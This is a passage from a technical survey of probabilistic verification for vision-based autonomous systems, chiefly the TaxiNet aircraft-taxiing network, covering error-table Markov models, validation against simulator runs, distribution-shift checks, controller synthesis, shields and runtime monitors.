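Pomalapally and colleagues compared these estimates with 1,000 runs of each complete route, for seven routes and four requirements. The estimates differed from the results of the complete runs by 0.039 on average. The largest gap was 0.116, for a requirement about sustained steering on a route with the pieces in random order, where the combined estimate was 0.426 and the complete runs gave 0.310. They attribute this gap to a mismatch between the states at the end of one piece and the states in which the runs of the next piece began.

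Like the taxiing summaries, they saved time through reuse. In 15 minutes of simulation per route, the combined method had 14.6 times as many runs as the other method and was somewhat closer to its reference values. When both methods had the same total simulation time for each route, they were about equally accurate.

### Is light the right way to divide the images?

The taxiing study assumes that the cell and the lighting condition together fix the probabilities of TaxiNet's readings. The researchers acknowledge that this avoids the inaccuracy of cells without removing it. The assumption also makes every dark image an independent draw from the same table, whether dusk or a storm caused the darkness. The paper does not specify the boundary between bright and dark.

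Tests of an earlier version of TaxiNet in a flight simulator suggest that brightness may not be the best dividing line. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* reports that this version consistently failed to follow the centre line in the dim early morning and also did badly on clear afternoons at two or three o'clock, but did very well at noon. The aircraft's own shadow caused the afternoon problem, since the fluctuations disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. Retraining removed this weakness from that version, and the network in the later study may not have it. If it does, the bright table averages over images with and without a shadow, and an aircraft that taxis with its shadow in view for a whole stretch has a higher risk than the one calculated from the bright chain.

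An engineer could add a third table for images with a shadow, and the summaries and the rule would work as before. But each split leaves fewer images per table. In bright light, the paper's printed columns already contain only 239 images of a centred aircraft pointing left and 262 of one pointing right, and the cells for the edge of the taxiway contain even fewer.

The model also changes the light abruptly, and only between stretches. Real dusk is gradual, and the researchers plan to extend the method to continuous changes. Neither existing table describes fog or snow, so those conditions would need their own tables. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that guarantees based on stored test data hold only while the system stays within a narrow range of operating conditions. They suggest combining such models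 with detectors that recognise unfamiliar images during operation, to detect when the guarantee no longer applies.

The researchers' caution about their absolute probabilities applies to both the bright and dark results. As with the run-time guard, the ranking is more credible than the exact values. The bright and dark chains have the same controller, motion and cells, so the gap between 0.030 and 0.551 comes from their different tables of readings.

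## Comparing the computed probability with runs of the real loop

An engineer can test a computed failure probability by comparing it with the failure rate in runs of the complete loop, on a taxiway or in a simulator. A single computed probability should lie within the confidence interval for the observed failure rate. If the model gives an upper bound instead, the observed rate should not be clearly above it. The runs must match the model in starting position, length, controller, lighting and definition of failure, because a mismatch in any of these can cause as large a discrepancy as an error in the model.

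### How many runs a test needs

The number of runs depends mainly on how rare failures are. At 95% confidence, a test needs approximately:

| Failure rate | Runs without a failure, to show that the true rate is no higher | Runs to measure the rate to within a fifth of its value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 9,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 960,000 |

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) estimates that each simulated taxi run takes about 6 seconds of computing, 40% of it spent drawing the camera images. At that speed, 9,500 runs take 16 hours and 960,000 take 67 days. *SAVER* uses only 381 taxi runs, enough to measure a probability to within 10 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. A sample of that size can distinguish 50% from 20%, but not 1% from 0.01%.

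Testing the published taxiing chain would take relatively few runs because its failure probabilities are high. It gives a 0.468 probability of failing in some way within 29 moves, and 400 runs would measure a rate of that size to within 5 percentage points. At 46 seconds per run, this would take about five hours in real time. The chain for bright taxiways would take much longer to test because its failure probability is only 0.009 over 40 steps. Measuring that probability to within a fifth of its value would take about 10,600 runs, or nearly eight days.

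### The taxiing chain is still untested

Păsăreanu and colleagues planned to validate their models through hardware simulations, but no published study appears to have done this since. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* plots its upper limits against what it calls the true worst-case error probability, which is calculated exactly from the same chains rather than measured as a failure rate in runs.

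The published code doesn't specify how long a round lasts, so an engineer would have to decide that before testing the chain, and would also have to write a controller that gives only the chain's three commands. If the observed rate then differed from the computed probability, the cause could be the error table, the motion rules or the assumption that errors are independent.

To help separate these causes, the engineer could simulate the aircraft's real motion but draw each reading at random from the confusion matrix. If these runs differed from the chain, that would point to the motion rules, and if they differed from the complete loop, that would point to the readings, for example because errors persist or vary within a cell.

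Cleaveland and colleagues did compare their interval models with simulated runs, but for emergency braking.

### Failure rates from a flight simulator

The best-known failure rates for TaxiNet date from 2020 and are for an earlier version of the network. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, researchers from Berkeley and Boeing connected the system to the flight simulator X-Plane and tested it with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test situations and looks for failures.

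Each run lasted 30 seconds and began at a random time between 6 am and 6 pm, in random weather. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centre line, up to 30 degrees off course and up to 2,000 metres along the runway. To pass, it had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there. The researchers simulated over 4,000 runs with the original network, then retrained it in several ways and tested it again:

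| Network | Runs that passed | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| retrained on randomly chosen scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| retrained with extra scenes from difficult parts of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

With 4,000 runs, the sampling error on the 9.1% is about ±0.9 percentage points. The difference between 0.6% and 0.5% is about four runs and could easily be due to chance.

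One place on the runway caused a large share of the excursions. Between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings, the original system typically veered off completely. The starting points were spread evenly, so 7.5% of runs began in that stretch. If at least half of those runs left the runway, they account for between two fifths and four fifths of all excursions. A confusion matrix would average images of the crossing with all other images. Because the chain has no variable for distance along the runway, it would then represent many consecutive errors at the crossing as occasional errors spread along the whole runway.

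The researchers also repeated failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every repeated run passed, so the network's errors caused the failures. This agrees with the published chain, in which an aircraft with perfect readings never fails from any of the fifteen safe states.

The 9.1% still can't be used to test the chain. It comes from a different version of the network, and the controller in X-Plane produced a steering angle instead of choosing among three commands. The aircraft in X-Plane often started far from the line, while the chain's aircraft starts centred and straight. The chain also counts a heading error above 35 degrees as a failure and ends the run there, while an aircraft in X-Plane could turn back.

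Correcting for the starting position alone doesn't help much. With starting positions and headings distributed as in X-Plane, the failure probability is about 0.06 over 40 steps in the bright chain and about 0.39 over 20 steps in the dark chain. The simulator's rate lies between these values, but the range is wide enough to include most plausible rates.

### Different limits, different rates

Later X-Plane studies define failure in other ways. The limit is 5 metres or 5 degrees in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) and 6 metres in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023). Chakraborty and colleagues use 10 metres for one of their five runways.

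The choice of limit greatly affects the failure probability. In the published chain, the probability of going more than 8 metres from the line within three moves is 0.009, but the probability of going more than 4.8 metres from it, and so entering one of the outer cells, is about 0.11. Failure rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the limits match.

Chakraborty and colleagues look for the starting states from which the aircraft will leave the runway within 10 seconds, and don't report a failure rate. They have the simulator draw one image for each of about a million combinations of position, heading, light and cloud, and record the resulting steering command, instead of simulating a million complete runs. They then use a second neural network to work backwards from the runway's edges and find the dangerous states. This takes about 15 hours. The dangerous states fill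 25.75% of the space they examined, but that is not the probability of a failure, because a taxiing aircraft spends little time in most of that space.

Their results do offer a rough check on which side the chain's failures occur. The aircraft follows the line better from the left side, which they attribute to the clearer view from the camera on the right wing. In the chain, nearly all excursions happen at the right edge. This agreement is encouraging but weak, because their network is much smaller than Boeing's and uses the proportional steering rule.

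The effect of light in the study depended on the aircraft's position on the runway. At one point, the network misidentified a side marking as the centre line in the morning and steered the aircraft off the runway, while at night the marking was too dim to cause this error. At another point, the aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning but left it at night because the network failed to detect the centre line. Using one table for bright images and another for dark ones would average over these differences between positions.

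Chakraborty and colleagues also found that large errors on single images did not identify the dangerous states. The aircraft recovered from some states with large errors and left the runway from some with small errors, whatever threshold the researchers chose for a large error.

### Checking the error rates against new data

A model that passes a test in one set of conditions may be wrong in another if the mix of images changes, which researchers call a distribution shift. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* presents a way to check whether a model, in this case an interval MDP, still applies after such a shift. The method estimates how likely the network's error rates in the new conditions are to lie within the model's ranges.

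The method starts from the assumption that, in each cell, every possible list of reading probabilities is equally likely. It then updates this assumption with the new data. If reading $i$ occurred $n_i$ times in a cell with $K$ possible readings, the result is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to lists of numbers that add up to 1:

$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(1+n_1, \dots, 1+n_K).$$

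With $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ for the ends of the model's range for reading $i$, the confidence for the cell is

$$\Pr\bigl[\ell_i \le q_i \le u_i \text{ for every } i\bigr].$$

A program estimates this by drawing many lists $q$ and counting how many fall within all the ranges. Suppose a detector either finds an obstacle or misses it, and the model allows a detection rate between 81% and 88%. If the detector finds the obstacle in 85 of 100 new images, the confidence is about 0.67. If it finds the obstacle in 340 of 400, the observed rate is the same but the confidence is about 0.95. With 70 of 100, the confidence is below 0.01. An intermediate value can therefore mean either that the conditions have changed somewhat or that there are too few images.

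To get one number for the whole system, the researchers take the median over all cells. They considered the minimum, which is more cautious, but found it too sensitive to cells with little data. Their worked example illustrates this problem with a cell that has only 28 readings. Seven of the eleven possible values never occurred there, but the initial assumption still gives those seven a combined probability of 18% on average.

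Wider ranges in the model make the check easier to pass but lower the guaranteed safety probability. An engineer could get high confidence from a model too vague to be useful, so the confidence and the guaranteed probability have to be read together.

### Results for the waypoint and the hill-climbing car

The researchers tried the method on the simulated agent that steers towards a waypoint. They created shifts by adding a constant error to the agent's estimate of the waypoint's position, and collected 1,000 runs for each of four unshifted and ten shifted data sets. These are some of the results:

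| Added error, in units of distance | Observed success rate | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| none (four data sets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

The confidence was 0 for all ten shifts, so any threshold between 0 and 0.65 separates the two groups perfectly. But the shifts were very large. The agent succeeds if it comes within 2 units of the waypoint, so an error of 2.45 makes it steer toward a point outside the goal.

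The researchers left out all shifts between 0 and 2.45. They counted a shifted environment as outside the model only if the 99% confidence interval for its success rate lay entirely outside the model's range of 0.5837 to 1. For smaller shifts the two intervals overlapped, so this test couldn't show whether the model still applied. An engineer would most need the check in these cases. A shift that lowered the success rate from 100% to 70% would seriously reduce safety, but the experiment does not show whether the confidence would fall.

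The threshold of 0.5 that the researchers mention as reasonable is also open to doubt, because the median confidence in their test of tile sizes was only 0.31 to 0.46, even though they describe no shift there.

The unshifted runs are a weak test of the computed probability. The observed success rate of 100% lies within the model's range, but so would any rate above 58.37%. The model also includes every transition in the real runs, but this is easy to achieve when about four in five of the transitions it allows never occur in those runs.

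Simply counting successes gives a much stronger result here. If 1,000 runs produce no failures, we can be 99% confident that the success rate is at least 99.5%.

For the hill-climbing car, the researchers built the model from 100 noisy camera images per tile, then checked it against 50 new runs with the same amount of noise. As the ranges widened, the confidence rose and the guaranteed success probability fell, as in the waypoint example. They did not test a shift, so the evidence that the method detects shifts comes entirely from a simulation without images. They do print sample images with two and a half and five times as much noise, where the error in the estimated position is roughly twice as large as at the normal level. Checking the model against runs with that noise would have been a natural next step.

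### What the median can miss

In the taxiing chain, a median over cells could miss a change that greatly affects safety. Suppose dirt on the lens spoils the readings only when the aircraft is in either of the two outer position cells. This affects six of the fifteen safe states. Even if the confidence for those six falls to 0, the median still comes from one of the nine unaffected states.

The aircraft can leave the taxiway only from the outer cells. When it is in the far right cell and pointing right, its probability of holding course is 0.172. If the dirt raised this to 0.5, the most common path off the taxiway would become almost three times as likely. The check also covers only cells that occur in the new runs, and a short test may contain few images from the edge.

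The guarantee requires the error rates in all cells to lie within their ranges at once, so a median of 0.7 doesn't mean that the guarantee holds with 70% confidence. If each of the fifteen states had a confidence of 0.7 independently of the others, the joint confidence would be 0.7¹⁵, or about 0.005. With the waypoint model's 576 tiles, it would be practically 0. The median doesn't show that the safety limit is correct, though it may still be, because the cautious motion rules leave a large margin.

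The researchers suggest concentrating future checks on the states that carry the most probability in the model. This would help with states the system visits often, but the taxiway's edge is decisive even though the system rarely visits it. Weighting each cell by its effect on the failure probability would fit the purpose better and would also ignore harmless changes. For example, if TaxiNet began to confuse "left" with "far left" more often, the present check would lower the confidence, although both readings lead to the same command.

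### Learned image models as an alternative

The image models from the first section replace the camera but keep the real network. The one Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026 is a stochastic world model. It generates each image from the vehicle's state and a few numbers that describe the conditions. For emergency braking with colour images, the only condition is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees.

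An error table includes the effects of everything in the test images, even causes nobody has identified, but only in the proportions found there. A proof based on an image model covers only the conditions the model's designers chose, but it covers every value in the chosen range. It also allows conditions to change or stay the same at each step, so persistent errors do not undermine it as they undermine the chain. However, the proof only classifies each group of starting states as safe, unsafe or undecided, and does not give a probability.

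Error tables and image models also need different checks. The engineer checks an error table by comparing readings. To check an image model, Akinwande and colleagues compare generated images with camera frames kept out of training. On 1,002 taxiing frames, with brightness measured from 0 to 1, their best model had a typical pixel error of 0.032, compared with 0.041 for the generator that Katz and colleagues released. But a small marking that misleads the network may barely change an error averaged over all pixels, so the researchers also compare the network's estimates on generated and original frames. However, all their frames come from simulators.

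No shared benchmark exists on which to compare the two approaches. Both have a taxiing example with a network called TaxiNet or a variant of that name, but the similarity ends there:

| | Taxiing chain | Taxiing benchmark for image models |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 360 × 200, colour | 8 × 16, grey |
| Controller | three commands | proportional steering, updated once per second |
| Start | centred and straight | within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the line |
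| Limit | 8 metres, 35 degrees | 10 metres |
| Duration | chosen number of rounds | 16 seconds |

Emergency braking in CARLA comes closer, since both approaches have been tried there, but with different networks and controllers.

The image-model benchmark could still provide the missing test of error tables. Katz and colleagues released 10,000 taxiing frames with known positions and headings. An engineer could run the small network on these frames, build a confusion matrix from the results and set the length of a round to the one-second steering interval. The resulting chain would give a failure probability for 16 seconds of taxiing, which the engineer could check against a few thousand X-Plane runs with the same controller and limit.

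## Using the model to change the controller or the perception system

If the computed risk is too high, a developer can retrain the network, redesign the controller, or add a component that intervenes during operation. The taxiing chain helps the developer choose because it links every entry of the confusion matrices to the failure probability.

### Finding the misreadings that matter most

The sensitivity of the failure probability $F$ to an entry is the rate at which $F$ changes when that entry changes. Each row of a table must add up to 1, so a misreading can only become rarer if another reading becomes more common. If the correct reading takes up the difference, the sensitivity to reading true cell $s$ as $y$ is

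$$S(s,y) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha(s)(y)} - \frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha(s)(s)} .$$

The entry $z$ for reading a right-pointing aircraft as pointing left is 0.107. An aircraft that has turned right by mistake and then appears to be centred and pointing left will turn right again, past the heading limit. The probability of this within two moves is about 0.266 × 0.339 × $z$, so each percentage point of $z$ adds 0.0009. At the current value of $z$, this sequence accounts for nearly all of the total probability of 0.0098.

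The same misreading also helps to take the aircraft off the taxiway. The probability of leaving on the right within three moves is approximately

$$0.266\,(0.128 + 0.660z)(0.091 + 0.760z),$$

where the two brackets are the probabilities of holding course in the right and far right cells. Here $z$ appears twice, and each percentage point adds 0.0007 to the total of 0.0091.

The following table compares how four misreadings affect the probability of either kind of failure within three moves, calculated from the counts of Păsăreanu and colleagues. Without any change, that probability is 0.026.

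| Misreading | Entry | Test images | Effect of one percentage point | Failure probability without this misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pointing right, read as pointing left | 0.107 | 211 | 0.0023 | 0.003 |
| straight, read as pointing left | 0.304 | 2,139 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |
| right of the line, read as centred | 0.339 | 1,119 | 0.0006 | 0.006 |
| pointing right, read as straight | 0.377 | 744 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |

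Correcting the 211 images in the first row would raise TaxiNet's heading accuracy only from 70.0% to 71.9%, but it would remove almost nine tenths of the three-move risk. Correcting the 2,139 images in the second row, about ten times as many, would remove slightly more of the risk.

Over longer runs, the first correction is better. It lowers the long-run failure rate from about 2.3% to 0.8% per move, while the second lowers it to about 1.2%. The aircraft often points right for a good reason, such as returning from the left side, and a misreading is just as dangerous then. A developer should therefore calculate sensitivities for the horizon that matters. This takes little effort because PRISM can recalculate the result almost instantly after a small change to an entry.

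For TaxiNet, the calculation suggests training on more images of aircraft that point right. Dark images should come first, because the separate counts for bright and dark taxiways show that this confusion happens mostly in the dark. After retraining, the developer has to rebuild both tables with new test images, because other entries may have gotten worse.

Sensitivities depend on every assumption of the chain. The value 0.107, for example, is an average over all positions. If TaxiNet makes this error mostly on the left side of the taxiway, where an extra right turn is less likely to end in an excursion, the true sensitivity is different. A joint table for position and heading would show whether this is the case.

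### Searching for a controller that allows for misreadings

DeepDECS searches for a better controller without changing the network. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that travels between waypoints and may collide with another moving agent. At each waypoint, a network reports whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to wait or go. The probability that the robot finishes without a collision must be at least 0.9. Among controllers that meet this requirement, the researchers want those with the best trade-offs between safety and travel time.

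The first of the three stages measures how far the network's reports can be trusted. DeepDECS runs one or more quick checks on each test input and builds a separate confusion matrix for each combination of results, so $n$ checks give $2^n$ matrices. The researchers used two checks. One passes an input if the network's confidence, after calibration, is at least 0.8. The other passes it if no small change to the input can alter the network's answer. These are the counts for the confidence check:

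| True situation | Check | Reported as collision course | Reported as clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| collision course | passed | 2,302 | 180 |
| collision course | failed | 2,786 | 353 |
| clear | passed | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| clear | failed | 8,447 | 8,571 |

The check passes 28,843 of the 49,000 inputs. When the way is clear, the network is right for 95% of the inputs that pass and 50% of those that fail. (Elsewhere the paper describes a much smaller test set, a fifth of 20,000 simulated cases.)

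The second stage adds these results to a model that a developer has written as if perception were perfect. For true class $k$, report $y$ and check results $v$, the probability is

$$\Pr(y,v \mid k) = \frac{C_v[k,y]}{\sum_{v'}\sum_{y'} C_{v'}[k,y']} .$$

A run-time guard discards a reading that fails its check, whereas a DeepDECS controller still uses the reading but may respond to it differently. In the robot's model, a nearby agent is on a collision course a quarter of the time. Given that rate and these counts, a report of "clear" is wrong 1.8% of the time if the check passed and 9.6% of the time if it failed.

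In the third stage, a program tries different controllers and PRISM calculates the results of each. For the robot with one check, a controller consists of four probabilities of waiting, one for each combination of report and check result. Trying each in steps of 0.1 gives 14,641 controllers. Four simple ones show the trade-off, calculated here from the counts above and the model's travel times:

| When the robot waits | Probability of no collision | Expected time |
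|---|---|---|
| never | 0.80 | 10.5 s |
| after "collision course", if the check passed | 0.87 | 10.8 s |
| after every "collision course" | 0.97 | 12.3 s |
| always, except after "clear" with a passed check | 0.99 | 14.0 s |

Only the last two meet the requirement. With perfect perception, the robot would never collide and would need 11.2 seconds.

Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore it. Even a check that is always wrong is useful, since the controller can act on the opposite of its result. In their experiments, one check improved the trade-offs considerably, and a second improved them much less.

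Their other case study is a car that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the controller chooses among visual, acoustic and vibrating alerts. Over 45 minutes, a risk score must stay below 100 and a nuisance score below 6,000. The researchers also designed controllers on the assumption that the network is always right. None of those controllers was predicted to meet both limits, and their actual results differed from the predictions.

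The searches took under an hour on a laptop for the robot and five hours on five processors for the car. During operation, the checks take 0.2 to 110 milliseconds per reading. Neither network uses camera images, though. The robot's network receives five numbers about the other agent's position and motion, and the car's receives measurements of the driver and the vehicle.

A small experiment with the taxiing chain shows what such a search might find. After the reading "centred and pointing left", the published controller always turns right. If it turned only half the time and otherwise held its course, the probability of failure within three moves would fall from 0.026 to 0.018. If it never turned after this reading, the probability would rise to 0.029, because aircraft that were actually pointing left would roll off the left side. Over longer runs, turning half the time would lower the failure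 rate only from about 2.3% to 2.2% per move, because changing the response to one reading cannot make up for a network that often misses a right-pointing heading.

DeepDECS inherits the chain's assumptions that the test data are representative and the errors independent, and it treats measured error rates as exact. Independence matters a great deal for the robot, because waiting helps only if the next reading doesn't simply repeat the last error. Calinescu and colleagues warn that a controller designed with summer images may violate its requirements in snow. A follow-up, *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), remeasures the error rates when the network is updated, then computes a new controller while the system runs.

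### Blocking risky commands during operation

A controller that responds only to the latest reading ignores useful information from earlier steps. For example, a reading of "pointing left" is suspicious if the aircraft has just turned right. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses this history in a shield, a program that checks each proposed command and blocks it if it is too risky.

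Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is an MDP in which the controller cannot see the true state and receives only readings whose probabilities depend on it. The shield keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every true state. After command $u$ and reading $y$, it updates the belief $b$ to

$$b'(s') = \frac{\alpha(s')(y)\sum_s T(s,u,s')\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''}\alpha(s'')(y)\sum_s T(s,u,s'')\,b(s)},$$

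where $T(s,u,s')$ is the probability that command $u$ takes the vehicle from $s$ to $s'$. The sum in the numerator predicts the motion, and the factor $\alpha(s')(y)$ gives more weight to states in which the reading is likely.

Scarbro and Mangal replace each error rate with a Clopper–Pearson interval. Many beliefs are then possible, and the shield tracks a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. In their two-state example, the probability of state 1 starts between 0.4 and 0.6. The reading that arrives has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest updated probability of state 1 is

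$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.538,$$

and the highest is 0.871. A command that is safe only in state 1 is therefore safe with a probability of at least 0.538. The shield blocks it if the required probability, $\beta$, is 0.6.

If the intervals contain the true error rates and every allowed command that suits the true state keeps the vehicle safe, the probability of staying safe for $H$ steps is at least $\beta^H$. This bound falls quickly as $H$ grows, reaching 0.12 after 20 steps with $\beta = 0.9$.

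The researchers tested the shield on a taxiing model with TaxiNet's published error rates, the same fifteen safe states and a controller trained by trial and error. Each setting had 200 simulated runs of 20 steps. A run counted as stuck if the shield blocked every command. These are the results at the setting with the fewest failures for each shield:

| What the shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
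|---|---|---|---|
| history, with intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| history, with measured rates taken as exact | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| possible states, without probabilities | 9% | 91% | 0% |

The last two shields avoid failures mainly by stopping nearly every run. Using history clearly helps, but the evidence for using intervals is weaker. Each percentage has a margin of error of about six or seven points, and the researchers picked the best of nine values of $\beta$ after seeing the results. At $\beta = 0.95$, the interval shield failed in 34% of runs, almost as often as the simpler one. At $\beta = 0.9$, the simpler shield failed in 36% of runs but got stuck in only 1%, so 63% finished safely. The simpler shield also takes about 9 microseconds per decision, compared with 83 milliseconds for the interval shield.

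For an aircraft, getting stuck could mean stopping and calling the pilot, which is much better than leaving the taxiway. But it would happen in about one run in five, with each run lasting perhaps half a minute. The study reports no runs without a shield, so it is unknown how much the shield reduces the risk. The published controller fails with probability 0.345 over 20 moves from a centred and straight start, but those conditions may not match the study's.

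The benefit also depended on the task. On a grid with 50 states and only three possible readings, the interval shield reduced failures from 16% to 5.5%, but 80.5% of runs got stuck. In a pole-balancing task where each reading nearly identified the state, at least 97% of runs finished safely with every shield that could be run. A task with 344 states was too large for the interval shield.

The shield uses the same cells and motion rules as the chain. It allows error rates to change from step to step, but only within intervals estimated from representative images. Persistent errors are a particular problem because the shield treats every reading as new evidence. If one skid mark causes five identical misreadings, each one shifts the shield's estimate further toward the wrong state.

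A vehicle can also respond to doubtful readings without blocking commands. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, estimate the set of true states that could have produced a reading and give the controller the most dangerous one. For example, a car following another vehicle would assume the shortest plausible distance between them. This prevented safety violations in 33 of 45 simulated driving scenarios that had previously ended in them, and lengthened the corrected journeys by 2.8% on average. The other 12 remained unsafe because the estimated sets did not always contain the true state.

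### Deriving requirements for the network

Unlike the methods so far, the one in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does not need error rates. It works backwards from the error states through the rules for the controller and the motion, marking every report that leads to an error. The unmarked reports form the weakest assumption, the least demanding condition on the network that still guarantees safety.

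The example has three position cells, with boundaries 2.7 metres from the centre line, and the usual three heading cells. If the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, TaxiNet must report "centred and pointing right", "on the right and pointing straight" or "on the right and pointing right". Only these reports make the controller turn left, so the first two are harmless even though they are wrong.

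The paper reports error rates for these cells, from which we can estimate how often TaxiNet meets each requirement. The calculation treats position and heading errors as independent, as the original chain does.

| True state | Commands that avoid an error | Exactly correct reading | Reading that meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, pointing right | turn left | 31% | 74% |
| right, straight | turn left or hold course | 41% | 88% |
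| centre, pointing right | turn left or hold course | 50% | 90% |
| left, pointing left | turn right | 31% | 97% |
| left, straight | turn right or hold course | 22% | 99% |
| centre, pointing left | turn right or hold course | 92% | 99.8% |

The network identifies the exact cell least often in the state "left, straight", but almost all of its misreadings there are harmless. Both the requirements and the sensitivities suggest focusing on aircraft that are on the right and pointing right. A developer can test the requirements on single labelled images, and Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest training the network to meet them instead of always requiring the exact cell. Boeing was using them to help write requirements for the network.

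The monitor described earlier, which stops the aircraft when safety is no longer certain, is based on a second version of the assumption that refers only to the reports. For this example, the monitor has seven states, and the program built it in 0.08 seconds. With 101 position cells, it has 301 states and took 82 seconds to build.

The figure of seven equals the number of safe states the aircraft can reach in the model. The motion rules are deterministic and the starting state is known, so the monitor can work out the true position from the commands alone. It then stops the aircraft just before a command that would cause a failure. With the printed error rates, it would do so within the first two readings in about 8% of runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues find that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as runs get longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

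The guarantee doesn't require representative images, and it holds even if errors persist or someone manipulates the camera. But it depends more on the motion rules than any other method here. A real aircraft turns by slightly different amounts each time, and gusts push it sideways, so its true position would soon differ from the one the monitor calculated. A more realistic model would allow for several possible positions after each command, and the monitor would then have to stop the aircraft more often.
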